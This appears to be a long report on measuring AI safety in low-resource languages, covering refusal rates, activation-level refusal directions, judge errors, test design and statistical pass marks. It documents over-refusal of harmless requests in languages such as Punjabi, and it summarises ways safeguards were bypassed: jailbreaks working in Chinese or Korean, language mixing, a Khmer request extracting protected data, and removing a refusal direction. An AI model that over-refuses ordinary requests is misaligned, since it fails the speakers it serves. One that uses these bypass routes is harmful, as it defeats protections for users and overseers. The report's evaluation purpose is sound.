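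Grok did well on IndicSafe but poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two tests used different versions of Grok and different requests, with IndicSafe including more provocative opinions and misinformation and fewer requests for help with a crime. A developer should therefore be careful about assuming that a ranking of models from one test will hold in another, even in the same language.

### When a refusal is not a sign of safety

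A model that refuses everything in Punjabi would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests. In IndicSafe, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi, such as requests for plain facts. Such refusals are also a failure for Punjabi speakers. Because the model refuses so many harmless questions, its refusals of harmful requests in Punjabi are weak evidence that it recognised the harm.

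The simplest check is to subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the refusal rate for harmful ones. A model that refuses at random scores zero. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured both rates in 23 languages for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its results for the six low-resource languages are below, with the rate for harmful requests first and the rate for harmless requests second.

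| Language | Script | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 22.9% / 9.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 86.2% / 1.0% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% | 72.7% / 14.4% |
| Burmese | Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 40.2% / 8.0% | 54.9% / 3.8% |
| Khmer | Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 44.8% / 5.2% | 74.3% / 5.4% |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 40.9% / 4.8% | 67.0% / 5.8% |
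| Yoruba | Latin | 43.5% / 39.8% | 20.8% / 9.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% |

Qwen distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less well in Yoruba than in Swahili, even though it refuses almost twice as many harmful requests in Yoruba. In Yoruba, its refusal rate is less than 4 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with about 14 points in Swahili. In Amharic, it answers almost everything, harmful or not. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, tended to label responses as refusals when people did not, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower.

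Incoherent answers cause a similar error. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models on harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages and had GPT-5.6 Sol score the answers for safety, cultural understanding and quality of language. They often found "incidental non-assistance", where the model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is broken, incomplete or beside the point. Qwen's low-quality Hausa refusals, which Lemofouet and colleagues described in their other study, are an example. This protection disappears when the developer improves the model's grasp of the language.

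Jailbreaks can fail because a model understands a language poorly. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two small models refused elaborate role-play requests more often in Bengali than in English, by 27.8 and 41.1 points, and their answers outside English were less harmful. This is probably because the models followed the long stories poorly. The testers also cut answers off at 768 tokens, and many scripts need more tokens to say the same thing, so a harmful answer in Bengali was more likely to stop before it became useful. IndicSafe's limit was 200 tokens, which may account for some of the ambiguous labels in languages such as Odia and Kannada.

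A model can be safer in a low-resource language even when it understands the requests. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in such languages because it had misunderstood the requests. Only 2.2% of the answers showed incomprehension, and after they corrected for this, Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English. A low failure rate in Bengali can therefore be real for a large model, but a developer should check that a small model answers harmless requests well in Bengali before trusting a low rate there.

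### Why safety training does or does not carry over

When a small model helps with a crime in Amharic, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which happened from the response alone, but in open models they can find out by examining the numbers the model computes while processing the request.

Aziz and colleagues averaged those numbers separately for many harmful and harmless requests in ten high-resource languages, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. When they removed this direction from the models' calculations, the refusal rate for harmful requests in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Llama and Gemma. So the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

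The same scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, usually quite well. But all the scores were lower, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the model refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals.

Repairing this kind of failure in an open model takes fairly little data. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to adjust when the model should refuse. This raised the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5. The repair did not work everywhere. In most of Qwen's remaining failures, the added classifier correctly marked the request as harmful, but the model answered anyway.

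Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found worse results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They calculated a refusal direction from English alone and measured how much of it remained when the harmful requests were in another language. Less than 10% remained for nearly every pairing of model and language, with the exception of Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture made little difference, so unfamiliar references were not the main problem.

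The two results are partly compatible, because a signal can be much weaker than in English and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they conflict in places. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative value, meaning that harmful requests moved away from the English direction, while Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in every language. The teams used different requests and looked at different layers of the models. Oppong and colleagues also warn that their evidence is correlational, and that the models break Amharic words into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark covering 18 languages, is more consistent with the pessimistic result, since models represented harmful content in its lowest-resource languages in a way almost unrelated to English.

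Both teams did find models that understood a harmful request and complied. In one of Oppong and colleagues' examples, Mistral answered such a request in fluent, grammatical Swahili. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a model's fluency in Swahili as evidence that it is safe in that language.

Training history probably explains much of the variation. In the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, safety training mostly helped languages that were already well represented in pretraining. One study in the review found that further training on a new language weakened a model's safeguards, even though the added text was harmless. A company that adapts a model to Hausa should therefore also repeat its English safety tests.

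### Predicting safety in an untested language

For small models, the amount of text in an untested language is a better guide to safety than the language's script or relatives. Across their three models, Aziz and colleagues found refusal rates for harmful requests of 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They grouped the languages by the same Common Crawl thresholds that Kanepajs and colleagues use. Most of the drop was in languages that make up less than 0.1% of web text. A developer whose small model has good results in French has some reason to be optimistic about Greek, but much less about Khmer.

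Among low-resource languages, the amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of how often a model refuses harmful requests. Llama refused 44.8% of them in Khmer and 9.8% in Amharic, while Gemma refused more than 70% in both. Any forecast for Amharic therefore has to be made for a specific model.

The evidence on whether a language's script affects safety is mixed. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models would agree with a user's false or harmful opinion in 38 languages. The study gave each model two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that didn't, and recorded which one the model rated as more probable. A language's resource level alone explained between 32% and 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this by 18 to 31 percentage points.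 The models did worst in languages with their own script, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

This result is less reliable as a forecasting rule for two reasons. First, it covers only 38 languages, so adding many categories of family and script will improve the fit somewhat by chance. Second, once refusals of harmless requests are subtracted, the refusal rates measured by Aziz and colleagues are usually better for Khmer and Burmese than for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters. Agreeing with an opinion and helping with a crime are different failures, and script may affect one more than the other.

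Whether a language is related to a tested one is an even weaker guide to its safety. Hindi, Marathi, Odia and Punjabi are all related, but in IndicSafe, Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers than average, while Odia and Punjabi had more ambiguous answers and refusals. Hindi and Marathi share a script, and Odia and Punjabi each have their own, which suggests that script or the amount of text mattered more than ancestry. Results for the same language can also differ between models. Part of the English refusal signal carried over to Swahili in Llama, but in Mistral and Qwen the signal was slightly negative. Since a Swahili result in one model doesn't even predict the Swahili result in another, it is poor evidence about a related language such as Zulu.

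The model's training data is more informative than any of these. Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, agreed with bad opinions 19.5% of the time in Shah and colleagues' low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and 20.5% of the time in high-resource languages. In languages its training had not covered, the rate was 56.8%. The gap was slightly larger on dangerous subjects than on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to how many fragments a model splits each word into. That is plausible, but Sarvam-M also had more Indian-language text to learn from, and the study can't separate the two effects.

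Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this inference for large models. They left out one language at a time and predicted the answers in that language from those in the other nine. Their predictions scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while predictions based on past rates for each language did no better than chance. So a developer who knows how a model handles a set of requests in nine languages can guess quite well which of those requests will cause trouble in a tenth.

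This result offers limited reassurance because the score measures only whether the method ranks answers correctly. If every request were somewhat more likely to fail in the new language, the ranking would stay the same and the score would not drop. A developer can therefore use the result to identify which requests are more likely to fail, but not to estimate how often the model will fail. The result also comes from ten languages that developers have had some reason to care about, and may not extend to a language with a hundredth as much text as Javanese.

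Even among languages with plenty of text, safety results can vary unexpectedly. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in 18 languages, none of them low-resource. In this part of the study, they asked the models to judge whether other texts were harmful and did not test the models' own replies. On users' requests involving general harms, average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 out of 1, with little difference between languages. On requests that broke rules specific to a country or region, the averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.84. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 0.91 in Arabic and 0.74 in Japanese, although Japanese has more web text.

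The test suggests that large models recognise familiar kinds of harm about equally well across major languages. However, a model that recognises these harms may still not know what is illegal in Japan, and the small models showed that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it.

A pattern that holds for plain requests can also fail under attack. Ma and colleagues report that under one jailbreak technique, Grok 4.1 Fast answered safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues' results alone would have suggested that Grok does better outside English. A developer needs separate estimates for ordinary harmful requests and for jailbreaks, and neither will cover people who mix languages in a sentence, as many bilingual speakers do every day. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which mixing languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time.

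### How far the results apply to the models of late 2026

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can look inside them and afford to run them. This evidence is relevant to anyone launching such a model, and people with poor internet access may have no alternative to one that runs on their own device. But the evidence is a bad guide to the largest models. Azime and colleagues tested both kinds on the same requests in October 2026. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the figures for African languages are averages over ten: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

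| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Difference | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

English results would not have revealed how much these models differ in the African languages. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same safety score in English but differ by 14 points in the African languages. The two Gemma 4 models, which Google DeepMind released under one name, differ by 5 points in English and 22 in the African languages. A statement that "Gemma 4" is safe or unsafe in Hausa would therefore mean little without specifying the model's size.

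Qwen3.5 4B is much newer than Llama 3.1 8B but does only slightly better. Extra training in the right languages helps more than being newer. A model the same size as Qwen3.5 4B, which its developers had adapted to African languages, scored 50.6 in those languages, compared with 36.0 for Qwen, although it scored 8 points lower in English.

The result for GPT-5.6 Luna is the most encouraging in this literature, with some reservations. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company and may favour answers that resemble its own. One language could also have scored as low as 67 without changing the average, if all ten counted equally. Although the drop is only 2.1 points, it nearly triples Luna's shortfall from a perfect score, from 1.2 to 3.3.

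None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. It is reasonable to expect them to lose little safety in widely spoken languages, as Luna does, but newer models sometimes do worse than older ones, as Fable 5.1 did.

Before testing, a developer with a small model should assume that it has about half as much protection in a low-resource language as in English, and possibly almost none. For a recent large model in a language such as Hausa or Zulu, the best available starting estimate is a loss of 2 to 5 points on direct harmful requests. That estimate doesn't cover jailbreaks, long conversations or medical advice. These studies don't support any estimate for languages with much less text, such as Fongbe.

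## Estimating safety with few speakers and no test set

Published research gives a rough starting estimate of a large model's safety in Hausa, but none for Fongbe. To get its own estimate, a developer has to choose the language, build a set of prompts, find speakers, grade the model's answers and compare the result with a pass mark set in advance. For one language, this takes a few hundred prompts and perhaps four or five people. Mistakes are easy to make, and most of the common ones make the model look safer than it is.

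Developers can run one inexpensive check without any speakers of the language. To check Hausa, for example, the developer gives one copy of the model a short text, and a second copy tries to find out a fact from it by asking questions in Hausa. A simple program then checks the answer. If the two copies usually fail, the model probably can't hold a useful conversation in Hausa, and a safety test would mostly measure incoherent output. If they succeed, a safety test is worth the speakers' time. Success doesn't show that the Hausa is good, since two copies of one model can share mistakes that would confuse a Hausa speaker.

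### Choosing which languages come first

Nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an industry body of large AI developers, suggests sorting them into three tiers:

- full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources
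- basic evaluation for a further group
- a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with some targeted research

The brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or what the floor should be. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks, so its criteria fit harm through a language better than harm to its speakers. For medical advice, a developer could rank languages by the number of bad answers it expects. Suppose people hold a million conversations a month in one language, 2% of them medical, and the model gets 3% of those wrong. That makes 600 bad answers. A second language has only 50,000 conversations a month, but 10% are medical and the model gets 40% of those wrong, which makes 2,000 bad answers, so the second language should rank first.

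This ranking is unreliable if traffic is low because the answers are bad. People who get poor Hausa from a chatbot stop writing to it in Hausa. One sign of this is many conversations that start in Hausa and switch to English after a reply or two.

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to extend adversarial testing well beyond the languages that ordinary use would justify. An attacker can use any language, including one in which the product has almost no users. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary from Singapore's digital development agency, describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to get simulated apps to reveal protected data. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract the data from an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it at once when asked whether it knew any special words. This is one person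 and one app, and practice in one language may have helped in the other, but a developer that tested only its most-used languages would have missed the weakness in Khmer.

Testing many languages is practical here because a tester imitating such an attacker doesn't need a native speaker. A developer can machine-translate 100 harmful requests into 50 languages, translate the answers back and have specialists grade them in English. This identifies the languages in which the model is least safe, but it misses attacks that rely on slang, mixed languages or unusual spelling. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using native speakers for those. It also advises testing the bare model and the finished product separately, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or the filter around it failed.

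### The joint test led by Singapore

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful worked example, a government test that Singapore's AI safety institute led with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages.

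The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore ran the prompts and had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then graded the answers, and where they disagreed with the model, their grade was used.

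On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't show which model is which, so readers can't look up how Gemma 2 did in Telugu. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. English was usually safest, but on privacy it did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

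Safety varied more by type of harm than these averages show. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest in every language, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili) at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most languages. Even jailbreaks are too broad a category, since in French both models resisted over 90% of attempts that disguised forbidden words but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer.

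| Language | Judge and people disagreed | What the graders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | In one part of the test, 62% of answers came back in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Over 75% of one model's answers were in English |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Some answers gave a warning and then harmful hints |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Refusals were often indirect, and the judge missed them |
| French | 8.3% | Results depended heavily on the jailbreak technique |
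| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | One model answered half the prompts in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points |
| Malay | 5% or less | Answers drifted into Indonesian, English or even Japanese |
| English | 5% or less | Most disagreements concerned privacy |

The languages' overall scores are less comparable than they look in a table. Canada's team translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and none of them were jailbreaks. The Farsi score therefore omits jailbreaks, the category in which models did worst, so it would look better than the Korean score even if the models were equally safe in both languages.

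Vij and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They ran each language once, apart from some early repeats, with few graders and little cross-checking. They put the standing instructions and the attack into a single message, though a real product keeps them separate. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to anything a developer would launch now, but the record of how such a test goes wrong is still useful.

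### Building the prompts

A developer can rarely find a ready-made test set. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Only seven of those 27 focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that measure ability. People wrote only eight of the 37 entirely in the language being tested. Most of the others mix native writing with translated or machine-generated text.

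Translation is the obvious first step and keeps results comparable with English, but a small error can change what a prompt tests. In the joint test, an English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, and the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". Helping somebody copy handwriting is harmless, so the test loses a harmful request without anyone noticing. The Telugu translators worked from English versions of Japanese originals, so they inherited any mistakes in the English. One model then mistook a pupil's name in a question for part of the school's name, but it refused to answer, and the refusal counted as a success.

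Translation software may have safety training too, which can affect how it handles unsafe text. One team in the review by Mustafa and Wu found that ChatGPT declined to translate such text and sometimes softened it. Another team initially found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. It cut these rates to 12% and 3% by having a language model rewrite the text and people refine it.

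A developer can easily detect stilted or softened prompts by asking a speaker who has never seen the English to read each one and say what the writer wants and whether anyone would put it that way. If the speaker can't tell what the writer wants, or thinks a harmful request is innocent, the prompt needs rewriting. The translators are bad at this check because they already know what each prompt is supposed to mean.

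The check should also cover everyday language. In one Indonesian benchmark from the review, models that looked safe on formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often on colloquial ones. Yet 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks don't account for dialect or language mixing. For Hausa, a developer would want some prompts spelled the way people type on their phones and some with English words mixed in.

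Translating an English test set, however carefully, will not add harms that the original lacks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes one way to find such harms. In late 2024, the agency and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 specialists in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries to Singapore, and another 308 people took part online. Before testing any models, the specialists held workshops on which kinds of bias mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants put caste first, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants said that age bias in Vietnam tends to be against young people, so a test written in the United States would be designed to detect bias against older people instead.

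They then tried to draw out biased answers with ordinary requests, without any hacking. One request was for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matches local stereotypes. A reader in Ohio might see nothing wrong with the dialogue, and an LLM judge might also miss the bias without an explanation of what the names imply.

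The challenge is a good way to discover harms, but its percentages don't measure how often models give biased answers. Graders confirmed 49.2% of the submissions in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages, which IMDA calls success rates. But participants submitted only answers they already thought were biased, and earned points for finding them, so these figures measure how often graders agreed with participants. Agency staff also graded the English submissions, while an appointed annotator from each country graded those in its own language. The 18-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the models were more biased outside English.

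A developer can do both in order, first holding a workshop where a few speakers name harms and write prompts about each, then running every prompt and counting every answer. The prompts shouldn't force a failure. If a prompt makes the model choose which of two groups commits more crime, the model may pick whichever group comes first. IMDA suggests swapping the order to check for this.

Local prompts can change the result a lot. In the review, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on a Chinese benchmark built around Chinese values, but only 1.6% and 3.1% of the time on two simpler Chinese sets. A model can therefore pass one test in a language and fail another badly. Part of the gap comes from the first benchmark's harder questions, so the figures don't show how much local knowledge is worth by itself.

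For a first estimate, a reasonable set might have 200 translated harmful prompts, 100 harmful prompts written by speakers of the language, and 150 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal. The developer should report results for the three groups separately. If the model fails much more often on the speakers' prompts than on the translated ones, the translated set doesn't cover some of the harmful prompts that the model handles badly.

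### Finding speakers and looking after them

Finding the right people is probably harder than paying them, because a company with no Hausa-speaking staff can't easily tell a good Hausa grader from a bad one. One project in the review by Mustafa and Wu paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts in 28 languages. If writing or adapting a prompt takes ten minutes and grading an answer takes two, then preparing 450 prompts and having two people grade each answer would take about 105 hours and cost between $2,000 and $5,700 at those rates. The times are guesses, but even three times that cost would be small for a company that trains large models.

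Results from small teams look more consistent than they should because fewer graders means fewer chances to disagree. In the joint test, one person graded all the Farsi answers and one graded all the Telugu. Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their own minds when they saw an answer again. This doesn't show that Korean is harder to grade than Farsi, because the only Farsi grader had nobody to disagree with. At least two people should therefore grade every answer separately, and the developer should publish how often they differed. If that figure is missing, the test probably had only one grader.

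Two graders from the same city may also agree with each other without being representative of the language's speakers. An Arabic benchmark in the review collected prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, and about two thirds of them came from Egypt. For Hausa, a developer would want graders from Niger as well as Nigeria, and both women and men. The developer would also want at least one grader who knows the subject, because a fluent speaker who has never treated tuberculosis may not notice that advice about it is wrong.

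Grading can be good even in a language with little text. Mustafa and Wu cite a contest on detecting hate speech in English and three Indian languages. Annotators agreed most in Bodo, which had the least text of the four, with a kappa of 0.63 against 0.37 in English. The best system also scored highest in Bodo. A few well-trained people can produce better data in a language with little text than a careless team produces in English.

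Grading can harm the graders, who read about suicide, abuse and violence, often in their first language, where it may affect them more. The Frontier Model Forum says that multilingual work makes protecting them harder, but gives no details. Sensible measures would include letting graders decline whole subjects, limiting their hours on disturbing material, mixing in harmless answers, and offering counselling in a language they are comfortable in. Anonymity matters more than it does in English, because when only a few dozen people work professionally with a language, naming the graders of a test about religion or separatism could put them at risk at home.

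Testing prompts about weapons needs separate arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translators, online translation services and grading platforms can all leak dangerous details. Export-control law may also restrict who is allowed to see the prompts. Graders must know both the language and the science, and for many languages there may be nobody who does. The likely substitute is a vetted specialist working with a vetted translator. This is slow, so a developer should keep the weapons part of the test small.

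### Grading the answers

Disagreements in the joint test arose most often when an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. Asked in French how to remove a shop's security tag from a shirt, one model said that this could be illegal and then listed methods. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. The written rules also required the Cantonese grader to accept an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because it carried a disclaimer. A better rule is to ignore the warning and ask what the person could do after reading the answer that they couldn't do before.

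Graders also need a third label, besides safe and unsafe, for answers that are gibberish, off topic or in the wrong language. Many of the Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. Suppose 15 of 300 answers are unsafe and 90 get the third label. The failure rate is 5% of all answers but 7.1% of the other 210. The second figure is more useful, since the gibberish will go away as the model improves. The Telugu grader thought that a model nobody had tested properly in Telugu should mostly have said it didn't understand, but almost never saw one do so.

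Human grading is slow, so most developers use an LLM judge to grade most answers. The judge may also work poorly in the language. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, although Farsi speakers often explain first and decline afterwards. It flagged a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition when the man had an Afghan name, but accepted the same story in English about a man called Caleb. In French, a model instructed to protect a password revealed it by telling the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge recorded that the model had kept the secret.

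Filters fail in the same way. According to Mustafa and Wu, the guard model WildGuard scored 78.89 out of 100 at detecting harmful text in Singlish, the English-based speech of Singapore, but 2.32 in Tamil, which people there use on the same platforms. WildGuard would have passed nearly everything if someone had used it to grade answers in Tamil.

Knowing how often a judge and people disagree isn't enough to correct for this, because it doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. Japan's team published the full counts for 400 prompts per model.

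| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Share of unacceptable answers the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |

For these models, a developer relying on the judge would have reported at most half the true failure rate. The absence of false alarms is a little suspicious, because the human graders could see the judge's verdict and may have gone along with it when they were unsure. If so, the judge missed even more failures than the table shows. Graders should work without seeing the judge's verdict.

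Once a developer knows how often the judge is wrong in each direction, it can correct the result. The judge flags two groups of answers: the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake. In symbols, if *p* is the true unsafe rate, *c* the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and *f* the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then the flagged rate is *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives:

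**true unsafe rate = (flagged rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)**

Suppose the judge flags 4% of Hausa answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If it catches 95% of unsafe answers, the true rate of unsafe answers is 0.03 ÷ 0.94, or about 3.2%. If it catches only half, the true rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.49, or about 6.1%. A developer that measured the 95% catch rate only in English and used it for Hausa could therefore report about half the true rate.

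The formula needs values for *c* and *f* from the same language, and preferably from the same model. In Japan's data, a developer who applied the judge's 51% catch rate on Model 1 to Model 2 would have estimated a failure rate of 5.4% for Model 2, but people found 7.5%. Small samples also add a lot of uncertainty. If the judge catches 11 of 30 failures, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 56%, which would put Model 2's failure rate between roughly 5% and 14%.

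Measuring the false alarm rate takes an even larger sample when failures are rare. If a speaker writes 50 safe answers and the judge flags none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, which would more than explain a flagged rate of 4% even if no answers were unsafe. A negative corrected rate is a sign of this problem and means that the developer's value for *f* is wrong. If *c* and *f* are close together, the judge can barely distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones in that language, and no formula can correct its results.

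Speakers can estimate the share of unsafe answers without estimating *c* and *f* separately. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and flags 40. Speakers grade all 40, plus a random 200 of the 960 it passed. If they confirm 31 of the flagged answers and find 6 unsafe ones among the 200, then about 29 of the 960 are unsafe (6 ÷ 200 × 960). The total is about 60, or 6%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 9%. This method takes 240 human grades instead of 1,000, and it works however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes the range wider. With two speakers per language, it is probably the best use of their time.

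### Setting the pass mark before seeing the results

A developer should write down the pass mark before running any prompts, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to decide that a 5% failure rate is acceptable or that the four worst prompts were unfair. The written plan should give the number of prompts, the definition of a failure, the pass mark for each kind of harm, and what the developer will do if the model misses it.

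The mark should apply to the highest failure rate consistent with the results, since the rate in the sample can be low by luck. With no failures in *n* prompts, that limit is about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence. For 300 clean answers, the limit is about 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would give 300 clean answers about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The table gives the limit for other results.

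| Prompts | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These limits assume that the grader catches every failure. If a grader that catches only half of them flags nothing in 300 answers, the limit is about 2% rather than 1%. The limits also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and the model passes or fails all ten versions of a request together, the test is equivalent to 30 prompts, and a clean result allows a failure rate of about 10%. Finally, the limits apply only to requests like the ones in the set. If the workshop missed a harm, adding more prompts of the same kinds won't reveal it, and the developer will have to find it by reviewing live conversations.

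Small tests also often fail models that are safe enough. Suppose a test must show that a model's failure rate is below 2%. With 300 prompts, the model passes only if it fails at most once. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, would pass just 56% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, it could fail up to 12 times and still pass, so the same model would almost always pass. A developer that wants a strict limit must therefore pay for more prompts or accept that it will often withhold a language in which the model was safe enough.

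Some developers may prefer to test whether a model is less safe in Hausa than in English, which takes more data than people expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 3% failure rate in English and an 8% rate in Hausa, a developer needs about 320 separate prompts in each language. If the Hausa rate is 5%, the developer needs about 1,500. The best estimate for a recent large model is that its failure rate is 2 to 5 percentage points higher in a language like Hausa, so a test with 300 prompts in each language would often miss the difference. Japan's team had a similar problem with a set of only 48 privacy prompts. One model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of them in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

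Using a single mark for everything would be a mistake because some failures are much more serious than others. A wrong answer about whether to stop tuberculosis treatment can kill someone, while a clumsy stereotype in a short story is bad but rarely dangerous. Harmless requests also need a separate mark, measured on the finished product, because a filter can ruin a service even when the model handles the requests well. Mustafa and Wu describe a study in which a filter that blocks unusual-looking text stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries.

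Many first tests will end between a pass and a fail. Three failures in 300 prompts is an observed rate of 1%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.6%, which is too high to pass a 2% mark. The developer can run more prompts if the plan fixed how many in advance and the final calculation accounts for the earlier look at the results. If it keeps adding prompts and stops as soon as the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It should also run each prompt several times, since an app in the 2026 Singapore challenge protected its data on one attempt and revealed it on another when given the same prompt. Those repeats show how much the model's responses vary, but they don't count as new prompts.

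## Refusing or restricting requests in untested languages

A developer can limit what its model does in a language that it has not tested or in which the model failed its safety tests. The strictest limit is refusal by default, where the model declines every request in a language until someone has tested it. Milder limits include warning the user, declining requests only on certain subjects, and adding an extra check before the model answers.

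These limits have different effects on an ordinary request. Suppose a mother in Sokoto writes in Hausa that her child has a fever and weighs 12 kilograms, and asks how much paracetamol syrup to give. A standard dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 180 milligrams for this child. That is 7.5 millilitres of one common syrup (120 milligrams in 5 millilitres) but 3.6 millilitres of a stronger one (250 milligrams in 5 millilitres). The model should ask which syrup she has, because 7.5 millilitres of the stronger one would be about twice the standard dose.

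### How refusal by default works

The service first runs a language identifier, a small program that guesses which language a text is in. If that language has been tested, the request goes to the model. Otherwise the service declines, or replies in a tested language such as English. A reply in English helps only if the user or somebody nearby can read it.

A developer who bans untested languages to stop misuse has to check the language of both requests and answers. If the service checks only requests, anyone can ask in English for an answer in Hausa. If it checks only answers, a person can make a harmful request in Hausa and ask for the answer in English, which an attacker who doesn't speak Hausa would prefer anyway.

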